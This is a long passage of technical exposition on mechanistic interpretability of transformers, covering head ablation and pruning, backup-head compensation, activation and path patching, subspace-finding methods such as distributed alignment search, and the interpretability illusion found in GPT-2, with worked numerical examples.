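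Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to its vector. They then patched one head at a time and counted those with unusually large effects on the probability of the right name. With replacement, they found three S-inhibition heads and one name mover. With noise, they found two S-inhibition heads, no name mover, and a head that detects repeated names, which they had missed with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use. They recommend using replacement and measuring effects by the logit difference. With that measure, they found both of the known heads that work against the right name, but with probability they found only one.

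Ordinary patching lets a head's new output reach everything downstream, while path patching lets it reach only one chosen component. If patching an early head and patching a later head each change the answer, the early head may affect the answer only through the later one, or it may affect the answer directly while the later head amplifies the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two cases look identical under ordinary patching, but patching the direct path from the early head to the output changes the answer only in the second case.

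### Head pruning

In 2019, two studies found that trained models can work with far fewer heads than they have. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed one head at a time in a transformer that translates English into French. Only eight of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads changed the BLEU score significantly when removed, and in four of those cases the score improved. Many layers could work with a single head. The clearest exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered the model's BLEU score by 13.56 points, from 36.05.

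Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with those to which the model was least sensitive. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study, suggests a possible reason for such a limit. In its simplified task, a model could lose most of its surplus heads as long as it kept about one for each hidden feature of the data.

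Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave each head a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. An English-to-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU when the gates on 38 of its 48 encoder heads closed. But this training also adjusted the rest of the encoder, and some functions moved to the remaining heads. The result shows that ten encoder heads are enough for the task, but the original model may still have used the other 38.

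Voita and colleagues also compared each head's importance with its confidence. They called a head confident if its largest attention weight was high on average, and estimated its importance by tracing the model's output back through the network. Confidence and importance agreed reasonably well. Heads that attended to a neighbouring word had an average largest weight above 0.8 and tended to be important. The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which attended to the rarest words in a sentence but had a low average largest weight.

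The opposite mismatch, strong attention in an unimportant head, occurs in a transformer that makes predictions from tables. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that two heads in the first layer had about equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when ablated.

### Heads that read text in images

Ablation gives clearer evidence when a study compares the chosen heads with similar ones. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) placed random English words over photographs and asked four vision-language models to transcribe them. They converted each head's output at the final position directly into token probabilities and scored the head by the average probability of the correct word. When they replaced the outputs of the top-scoring tenth of heads with their mean over 1,000 examples, all four models lost the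 ability to transcribe the words.

Most of the high-scoring heads were in late layers, so Feucht and colleagues tested whether damage to any late heads would have the same effect. Ablating equally many random late-layer heads did less harm. The result is also stronger because the mean came from the transcription task itself, so it probably preserved whatever these heads add to every transcription and removed mainly the identity of the word. The experiment shows that the model relies on the group, but any single head in it might be dispensable.

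### Compensation by other heads

Removing an important head may have little effect because other heads make up for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the task with John and Mary, removing all three name movers lowers GPT-2's margin for the right name by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

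As a control, Gong and colleagues propose ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the heads selected by the ranking at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't compensate, the margin fell sharply. The main limitation is that someone must already know which heads to remove first.

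Compensation also occurs outside this task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. The later layers usually restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. One cause was the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Another was a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head's output.

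Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation works in this second way, without any component switching on. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a later component responds by subtracting 1.2. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit difference falls by only 0.8. The later component has only stopped subtracting, but it looks as if something had repaired 60% of the damage.

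To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose gradually in four models that judged statements true or false. A component that switches on should change little until the signal falls below some threshold, whereas one that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion. Of 81 downstream directions, such as single neurons, 68 responded reliably to the dose. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two others fairly well, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit too. When GPT-2 performed the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test responded along a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal.

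The two accounts differ on whether backup heads are inactive in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues describe them, or already counteracting the main heads. Either way, a small drop after ablating a head doesn't show that the model made little use of it.

### When patching and ablation disagree

A head can seem essential in a patching experiment and irrelevant in an ablation, or the reverse. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the reason in a simplified model where each component adds its contribution independently. If a component has activation $\alpha$ and each unit of activation moves the logit difference by $\beta$, then

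$$\text{effect of patching} = \beta\,(\alpha_{\text{donor}} - \alpha_{\text{receiver}}), \qquad \text{effect of ablation} = -\beta\,\alpha_{\text{receiver}}$$

Patching measures how much the activation differs between two prompts, and ablation measures its level on one of them. Neither limits the other. With $\beta = 1$, the plural sentence as donor and the singular one as receiver, two invented heads give opposite results:

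| Head | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Effect of patching | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

Head A favours "are" equally in both sentences, so patching misses it. Head B carries the subject's number but adds nothing on the singular sentence, so ablating it there has no effect. Ablating head B on the plural sentence would reveal its effect, so part of the disagreement between patching and ablation comes from the choice of prompt.

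The pattern is less consistent in real models. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) looked for it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five versions of the name task. Patching and ablation disagreed in most versions, but only weakly or not at all in at least one. In the model for tables, one head position had its largest ablation effect in layer 0 and its largest patching effect in layer 6.

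Direct contributions don't show which test to trust. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared each component's direct contribution with its patching effect in two reward models, which score answers during the training of other language models. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, so components with large contributions were not the ones whose replacement had the most effect. The components were whole attention and feed-forward layers, so single heads might behave differently.

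The practical remedy is to run both ablation and patching and report the results separately. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for sets of heads, because patching can change an answer even when other components preserve it under ablation. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) chooses heads with a fast approximation to patching, then removes growing sets of them to measure the effect on behaviour.

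### Copying a head's output into another prompt

Even a head that passes several tests may not have the function researchers assign to it. If a head selects addition, copying its output into a subtraction problem should make the model add. Quirke (2026) tried this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

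One head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looked important for problems about clock times. It ranked first in a set of five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability of correct answers to these problems by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of problem. Information about the task could be read from the head's output. After ablation, restoring its original output at the prompt positions reversed 82% of the damage.

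Quirke then copied the head's output from a time-addition problem into a time-subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding score rose by 1.338 in a control where both problems asked for the same operation. The head had apparently transferred something general about the prompt rather than addition specifically. Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that repaired most of the damage when restored at the prompt, and none of them clearly transferred an operation.

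To check that the method could detect a success, Quirke added a vector known to represent a task to prompts that didn't specify one, and the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite, which are closer to those in the head experiments. A small model trained on addition and subtraction gave a positive result in only one of three training runs. The full test also covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. The heads might therefore contain an operation that this method can't transfer, but repairing the damage in the original prompt isn't evidence that they do.

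### Behaviour outside the test prompts

A head may also do something different on text that the experiment leaves out. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool at Anthropic for inspecting heads across a wide range of text and applied it to the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found a head that helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The tool showed that this head also attends between the parts of long words, and from the end of a year such as 1776 to its first digit. Ablating it in a test about line breaks would measure only one of its three functions.

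Earlier work had also described a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. The head seemed to find whatever content the model was about to repeat, including multiple-choice answers. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on all text. The heads that read text in images are another example. When Feucht and colleagues asked about an animal in a picture, these heads attended to the animal. When they forced the heads to attend to a bird's wing, the model answered "feathers".

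One response is to repeat the ablation on other data. Michel and colleagues did this for both of their models and found that the effects of removing each head correlated across two datasets, with a coefficient above 0.5. Both datasets were for the same task, so the result doesn't show that a head matters equally in other tasks or languages.

Luger and colleagues instead used ordinary text to form the hypothesis that one head links places that don't belong together, then tested it on 185 controlled sentences. Each sentence listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. Its attention was harder to interpret in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier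 head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and when Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. These experiments show what the head responds to, but not how much the model relies on it, because they measure attention rather than the model's answer.

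## How a task-relevant subspace is found

Replacing a head's output replaces all the information in it. When a head copies information from "keys" to "cabinet", its output may contain the subject's number, but also its part of speech, meaning and position in the sentence. Only the number matters for the choice between "are" and "is". If someone copies the whole output from "The doors to the garden" into "The key to the cabinet" and the verb changes, the experiment doesn't show which part of the output changed it. Replacing the residual stream is even less precise, because every head and feed-forward network adds to it. A more precise experiment first finds the directions that carry the subject's number, then replaces only those.

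### Subspaces and projections

A direction is a vector of length 1. A subspace contains every vector that can be built by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a 70-dimensional subspace has less than 2% as many. The subspace's directions needn't line up with single neurons.

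The dot product $u \cdot x$ measures how far a vector $x$ extends along a unit vector $u$. Multiplying $u$ by this number gives the projection of $x$ onto $u$. For a subspace spanned by several perpendicular unit vectors, the projection is $Px$, where $P = UU^\top$ and the columns of $U$ are those vectors. The remainder, $x - Px$, lies in the orthogonal complement, which contains all vectors perpendicular to the subspace.

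Activation patching can then replace only the part of a vector inside the subspace:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{base}} + P\,(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. The base vector (2, 1) comes from a sentence with a singular subject, and the source vector (−1, 4) comes from one with a plural subject.

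1. Along the direction, the base has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.
2. The source has the value 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.6.
3. The difference is 0.6, and 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48).
4. Adding this to the base gives (2.36, 1.48).

The new vector has the source's value of 2.6 along the chosen direction and keeps the base's value of −1.0 along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6). Patching the whole vector would also have changed the perpendicular value to 3.2, along with whatever information it represents.

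### Attention outputs fill only part of the space

The heads of a layer don't use all the directions available to them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors each from attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. They subtracted the average and applied a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the vectors vary along them. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma_k$ that measures this spread. From these values they computed the effective rank:

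$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75 because most of the spread lies along one direction. The effective rank of attention outputs, summed over all the heads in a layer, was around 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with around 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The pattern held in models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

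Wang and colleagues also removed the attention output of a middle layer in Llama-3.1-8B and restored it gradually, starting with the directions in which it varied most. Restoring the first 39.1% of the directions undid more than 99% of the damage to the model's predictions. The same recovery took 95.3% of the directions for feed-forward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

The output matrix $W_O$ causes much of this concentration by shrinking some directions more than others. The later conference version of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the low rank to overlap between heads. If 32 heads each write to 128 dimensions, together they can fill all 4,096 only if they don't write to any of the same directions.

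To find the directions that matter for one task, the search has to include information about that task, because a low-dimensional attention output can still serve many tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, 39.1% of the dimensions is still about 1,600 directions, and they serve everything the layer's attention contributes to ordinary text. Subject-verb agreement might need only one of them. It might even depend on a direction outside the 1,600, because a direction that matters only for an uncommon construction adds little to the total spread and hardly affects the average prediction loss.

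### Difference of means, principal components and covariance

The simplest way to take the task into account is to compare two groups of prompts. To compute the difference of means, one records activations at the same layer and position for prompts with singular and plural subjects, averages each group, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. If the singular average is (1.4, 1.4) and the plural average is (2.0, 2.2), the difference is (0.6, 0.8), the direction in the earlier example. The method requires no training, but it yields only one direction, which includes every property that differs on average between the groups.

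Principal component analysis requires no labels. It applies a singular value decomposition to the centred activations and keeps enough directions to cover a chosen share of the variance, such as 95%. These directions span a subspace that describes the activations compactly, but the properties that vary most may have nothing to do with the task.

Suppose the first coordinate of each activation records the topic of the sentence (+10 for furniture, −10 for animals) and the second records whether its subject is plural (+1) or singular (−1). The first principal component is the topic, which accounts for 99% of the variance. When topics and numbers occur in every combination equally often, the difference between the plural and singular averages correctly gives the second coordinate. If three quarters of the plural sentences are about furniture and three quarters of the singular ones are about animals,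 the averages become (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and their difference, (10, 2), mostly represents the topic.

A third method finds the directions that covary most with what the task requires. Its inputs are a matrix $H$ with one activation per row and a matrix $Y$ with the corresponding targets, such as vectors representing the correct answers. From these, one computes the cross-covariance

$$C = \frac{1}{n} H^\top Y$$

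and applies a singular value decomposition to $C$. The leading directions on the activation side form the subspace. With two groups of equal size and the labels +1 and −1, $C$ is just half the difference of means. The advantage comes with many possible answers, because the method can then find several directions at once. But it has the same weakness when another property goes along with the answer.

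Multiplying $C$ by the inverse of the activations' own covariance matrix can correct for this, as linear regression does. In the invented example, the methods give these directions:

| Method | Topics balanced | Topics unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.05) |
| Difference of means, or cross-covariance | (0, 1) | (0.98, 0.20) |
| Cross-covariance with the correction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

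The correction magnifies directions with little variance, so with few examples it also magnifies noise. It can't help if every plural sentence is about furniture and every singular one is about animals, because number and topic can't be separated in such data.

These methods find directions that carry information about the task, but they don't show whether the model uses it, because none of them runs the model with a changed activation. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, raise the same objection to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. A probe may succeed because the classifier is powerful or has memorised its examples. The directions become evidence of reliance only when replacing the activations along them changes the model's answer.

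### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses such replacements to find the directions in the first place. It starts from a hypothesis about what the model stores, for example that the residual stream at "cabinet" in layer 10 contains the subject's number and that the model uses it to choose the verb. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect pairs of prompts and write down the answer that the hypothesis predicts after a swap. With "The key to the cabinet" as the base and "The doors to the garden" as the source, the prediction is "are". If both subjects are singular, it is "is".
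2. Choose the number of directions, $k$, and start with $k$ random perpendicular ones.
3. Replace the base activation along these directions with the source activation and run the rest of the model.
4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more probable, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
5. After training, measure how often the replacement gives the predicted answer on new pairs.

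In symbols, step 4 looks for the matrix $U$ that minimises

$$-\sum \log p\big(y^{*} \mid x_{\text{base}} + UU^\top (x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})\big)$$

where $y^{*}$ is the predicted answer and the columns of $U$ stay perpendicular with length 1. The output is a subspace and a success rate. The directions can have very little variance and still be found, because the search optimises their effect on the answer.

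The pairs need to differ in many irrelevant ways, as a small example shows. Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" rises by 5 for each unit along (0.6, 0.8) and doesn't depend on the perpendicular direction. The base is (2, 1) again. One plural source is (−1, 4) and another is (7, −2), and both have the value 2.6 along (0.6, 0.8). Replacing the base along two candidate directions changes the logit difference as follows:

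| Direction | Source (−1, 4) | Source (7, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | +3 | +3 |
| (0, 1) | +12 | −12 |

A search using only the first source would select (0, 1), which mixes the subject's number with something irrelevant. Across both sources, only (0.6, 0.8) consistently favours "are".

DAS results also depend heavily on the layer, position and $k$ chosen beforehand. If the hypothesis names the wrong layer or position, the search may fail even though the model uses the subject's number elsewhere. With a larger $k$, the search succeeds more easily but locates the information less precisely. Gradient descent looks for any directions that produce the predicted answer, so it can find some that the model doesn't normally use. A high success rate therefore shows that the subspace can control the answer, but doesn't establish that it normally does.

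### Starting from an attention weight

The methods described above start from activations or answers, but Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start from a single large attention weight and look for the information that caused it. For a head attending from one token to another, their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the goal as finding the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace they write to, such that the head would not have attended to the second token without what they wrote there.

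They first need a measure of how strongly a head prefers one position. The softmax is awkward for this because it isn't linear, so one can't divide an attention weight among the components that contributed to it. Franco and Crovella use relative attention instead. This is the score for the chosen position before the softmax, minus the average score of the others:

$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne j} s_{im}$$

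If "cabinet" gives "keys" a score of 5 and the other four words an average score of 2, the relative attention is 3. Relative attention is always positive when the attention weight is above an equal share, which is 0.2 for five words.

The next step splits the scores into separate channels. A head's query and key matrices act together as one matrix $\Omega$, and a singular value decomposition turns each score into a sum:

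$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ at the attending position with a direction $v_k$ at the attended one, and it is large only if the vectors at both positions have large components along these directions. Franco and Crovella choose the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the full relative attention. In the example, the relative attention is 3, so if one term contributes 3.1 and the others add up to −0.1, that one term is enough and its directions form the subspace.

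The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the same calculation can divide the relative attention among those outputs. The method again keeps the smallest set of outputs whose shares add up to the total. For example, it might show that "cabinet" attended to "keys" because one earlier head had written a particular signal at "cabinet". This takes one run of the model and no second prompt. The subspaces this method found were consistently small.

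The method assumes that singular vectors correspond to meaningful information, and Franco, Loughridge and Crovella investigated when this is true. They trained a small model that represented 20 features in 10 dimensions, where each feature was a direction representing one property of the input. One head had to attend from tokens containing one particular feature to tokens containing another. After training, $\Omega$ had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along those two features. They proved that this alignment is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, each singular vector is the feature multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix, which can tilt it away from the feature. In GPT-2 and Pythia, where the true features are unknown, they tested only whether a few singular vectors account for most of the attention, as expected if the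 vectors align with features.

Relative attention is also a rough substitute for the softmax. Suppose "keys" scores 5 and the other four words each score 1.5. The relative attention is 3.5 and the attention weight is 0.89. If the other four words instead score 6, 0, 0 and 0, the relative attention is still 3.5, but the weight on "keys" is only 0.27 because one of them scores higher than "keys".

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) revises the method to calculate the actual softmax. Each candidate signal is the output of one earlier component along one singular direction. The method ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. It repeats this for each head that the signals come from, tracing a network of signals back from the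 answer. In the name task with John and Mary, the average number of signals in this network fell from 639 to 154 in the smallest GPT-2 model and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction.

The traces show why a whole head can be too coarse a unit. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 is a name mover, a head that copies the right name to the answer. When the right name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", the head responded to a signal that an automatic procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, it responded to more general signals about sentence structure. Patching the whole head would have shown that it matters in both cases, but not that the signals differed. The descriptions of the signals are less certain. A language model wrote and graded them, and only 63% of those for GPT-2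 and 31% of those for Gemma-2 2B fitted their signals significantly better than random text.

Removing one candidate at a time doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, and the threshold depends on a rule of thumb. The traces also stop at feed-forward networks, so they don't show what led those networks to write their signals.

A more basic limit is that a signal can cause attention without affecting the answer. Franco and Crovella found signals that direct attention to sinks, from which a head often copies almost nothing. For the signals in the name task, Franco, Rohr and colleagues checked this separately by removing some from the residual stream. This barely changed the vector, which kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original, but it often measurably affected how well the model chose the name.

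### A subspace for factual relations

A model can infer from examples in a prompt, such as "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", that it should name capitals. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the covariance method to find where Llama-3-8B represents the relation it has inferred. The prompts covered 34 relations from a dataset of facts, and each prompt gave 12 examples followed by a new item to complete.

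They first copied the whole residual vector at the last position from a normal run into a run without a consistent relation, one layer at a time. This had almost no effect up to layer 14 and a rapidly growing effect after layer 21. They chose layer 30 of the 32-layer model and computed the cross-covariance between its activations and the output vectors of the correct answers. The subspace consisted of the leading directions that together covered 98% of the squared singular values, of which there were 73 in the main experiment.

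| Part of the vector replaced | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole vector | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |

The gap is between 40.0% and the 66.0% that the model achieved with the normal prompt. Replacing less than 2% of the dimensions recovered most of it, while the other 98% recovered nothing. In Qwen2.5-7B, a subspace of 45 out of 3,584 dimensions recovered 83.7% of the gap, and replacing everything else lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%. Random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect in a related test on Llama-3-8B. (Tang and colleagues also applied the method to prompts whose examples determine the output language.)

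The dimensions outside the subspace also carry useful information, at least when the prompt contains many examples, so the zero result for them doesn't hold in general. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues split the change caused by the examples into the part inside the subspace and the part outside, then added each part to a run without examples. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 12, accuracy rose from 39% to 58% with the outside part alone and from 51% to about 66% with the subspace part. The full model reached 75%. It is also unclear what the 40.0% baseline represents, because the paper describes it both as a run with corrupted examples and as a run with none.

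A larger question is whether the subspace represents the relation or the answer. By layer 30, the model may already have worked out that the answer is "Paris", and Tang and colleagues used the output vectors of the correct answers to find the subspace. Replacing the activation in that subspace could then insert "Paris" itself rather than the instruction to name a capital. The same doubt applies to their experiment on items with two known relations, in which they inserted the subspace activation for one relation into a run on the other. The model switched to the inserted relation's answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% without the replacement. But both prompts were about the same item, so the inserted activation may already have contained the new answer.

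Some results suggest that the subspace encodes the relation. Tang and colleagues wrote the same examples as symbols, as questions and as full sentences, and checked how the activations grouped together. On a scale from −1 to 1, activations inside the subspace scored 0.411 for grouping by relation and −0.007 for grouping by prompt format. Outside the subspace, the scores were 0.022 for relation and 0.173 for format. Much of the wording therefore seems to have little effect on activations inside the subspace. But the answers to one relation also resemble each other, since all capitals are cities, so the grouping could reflect the answers instead. A stricter test would replace the activation inside the subspace with one from a prompt about another country, and check whether the model still names the capital of the country in its own prompt.

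The size of the subspace depends on the procedure as well as the model. The 98% threshold is a choice, and the number of directions fell from 69 to about 61 when Tang and colleagues used more examples to estimate it. Their mathematical model of learning from examples implies that recovering the true subspace requires multiplying by an inverse covariance matrix, as in the earlier correction. The cross-covariance formula for the experiment omits this step, so some of the 73 directions might represent properties that only correlate with the answers.

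### How heads build a subspace from the prompt

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked which attention heads supply the information in a subspace. Their main task was a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description such as "dried grape" and must answer "raisin". With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1 70B gave the right word for 88% of new descriptions.

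Xu and colleagues found the subspace without using the correct answers. They first ran a singular value decomposition of each layer's activations and saw that the main directions changed quickly in the early layers, then stayed similar from about the middle of the model. They then applied generalised canonical correlation analysis to the later layers. This method chooses directions in each layer so that the concepts' positions along them agree as closely as possible across layers. To decide how many dimensions to keep, they shuffled the concepts separately in each layer 500 times and kept only the dimensions whose agreement across layers was higher than in most of the shuffled data.

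| Model | Layers | Dimensions of the subspace | Share of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 38–79 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16–31 | 1,250 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50–63 | 1,221 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22–28 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32–36 | 1,537 | 75% |

These subspaces are far larger than the 73 dimensions that Tang and colleagues found, partly because the reverse dictionary covers 1,854 objects. The methods also differ, since anything that stays consistent across layers can enter the subspace here, whether or not it helps predict the answer. When Xu and colleagues tried sizes from 64 to 2,048 dimensions, the effect of replacing the subspace kept growing with its size, so the causal tests give no reason to treat 1,180 as a natural boundary.

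To test the subspace in Llama-3.1 70B, Xu and colleagues corrupted one part of the prompt at a time, then restored only the subspace at the last position to its value from the normal run. They measured recovery in the log-probability of the right word, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with Tang and colleagues' accuracies. Restoring the subspace around layer 40 recovered 91% of the loss from corrupted descriptions in the examples and 88% of the loss from corrupted answers in the examples. Restoring it around layer 42 recovered 98% of the loss from a corrupted new description. When they instead removed the subspace from a normal run, the log-probability fell by more than 1 at the most affected layers, making the right word less than about 37% as probable as before. Performance didn't collapse, so some of the necessary information must also have been available elsewhere.

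They then patched one head at a time to find those that matter for the answer. When they corrupted the examples, the important heads were in layers 17 to 40, mostly before or just as the subspace appears. Those before layer 38 attended mainly to the descriptions, separators and answers in the examples. From about layer 40, the important heads attended more to the new description and the final separator. Xu and colleagues conclude that earlier heads use the examples to build the subspace and that later layers use it to find the word.

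To connect the heads to the subspace, they projected each head's output onto it. Let $A$ be a matrix with one row for the head's output on each concept, $X$ the corresponding residual vectors and $W$ the directions of the subspace. The head's contribution is

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert A W \rVert^2}{\lVert X W \rVert^2}$$

which compares the size of what the head adds to the subspace with the size of what is there. They also measured whether the two point in the same direction. In the early and middle layers, the heads that mattered in the patching experiment scored higher on both measures than other heads. For heads before layer 38, they used the subspace from that layer, on the assumption that what a head adds to the residual stream remains there.

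This makes it plausible that the heads build the subspace, but neither result tests this directly. The patching experiment shows that the heads affect the answer, and the projections show only how the heads' outputs align with the subspace in a normal run. A direct test would remove only the part of a head's output that lies in the subspace and check whether the later representation and the answer both change.

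The account also fits large models better than small ones. In the Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, restoring the subspace had a smaller advantage over restoring a random one. In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well or better. Xu and colleagues suggest that smaller models spread the information more widely. But in the smallest model, the subspace covers 75% of the residual stream, and a random subspace of that size contains three quarters of any vector's squared length on average. The comparison was therefore unlikely to show a large difference, even if the model relied on far fewer directions.

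## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how DAS can find a subspace that the model doesn't normally use. Replacing the activations in that subspace changes the answer through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. They call this an interpretability illusion.

### Changing the answer through an unused pathway

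Suppose one component of a model outputs a vector with two coordinates. The first is −1 when the subject is singular and 1 when it is plural, but no later layer responds to it. The second would make the model more likely to output "are" if it were positive, but it is 0 for every sentence. The component therefore does not affect the verb, and the model gets the subject's number from somewhere else.

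Now take the vector (1, 0) from a plural sentence and patch it into a singular one, (−1, 0), but only along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71):

1. Along the diagonal, the singular sentence has the value −0.71 and the plural one 0.71.
2. The difference is 1.41, and 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1).
3. Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, so the model moves towards "are", as if the diagonal encoded the subject's number. No other replacement has any effect:

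| Part replaced | New vector | Push towards "are" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect, and a dormant direction, which could have an effect but never varies. The patch uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one. The result, (0, 1), is a vector the component never produces in a normal run.

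Removing the diagonal doesn't reveal the problem either, because it turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), which also pushes the model towards "are". The diagonal therefore looks both necessary and sufficient, although the component plays no part in choosing the verb.

### A case in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the smallest GPT-2 model, using the name task with John and Mary. In this task, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the later name movers a signal that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. The feed-forward network of layer 8 lies between the two groups, but earlier research had found that it contributes little to the task. Its output matrix maps the values of 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the independent directions among the neurons are disconnected.

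They used DAS to find one direction among these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. The table shows how much each replacement reduced the logit difference between the right name and the repeated name. A reduction of 100% means the preference for the right name is gone on average, and a reduction above 100% means it is reversed.

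| Part replaced | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 14% |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component. For that column, the disconnected part is whatever three name movers ignore when they compute their queries.)

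Removing the part of each direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the feed-forward direction's effect but very little of the residual-stream direction's. Replacing all the neurons made the model slightly more confident in the right name. When Makelov and colleagues gave the feed-forward network random weights, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such a direction can exist without the network having learned anything about names. They expect to find one in every feed-forward network that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

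### The reply

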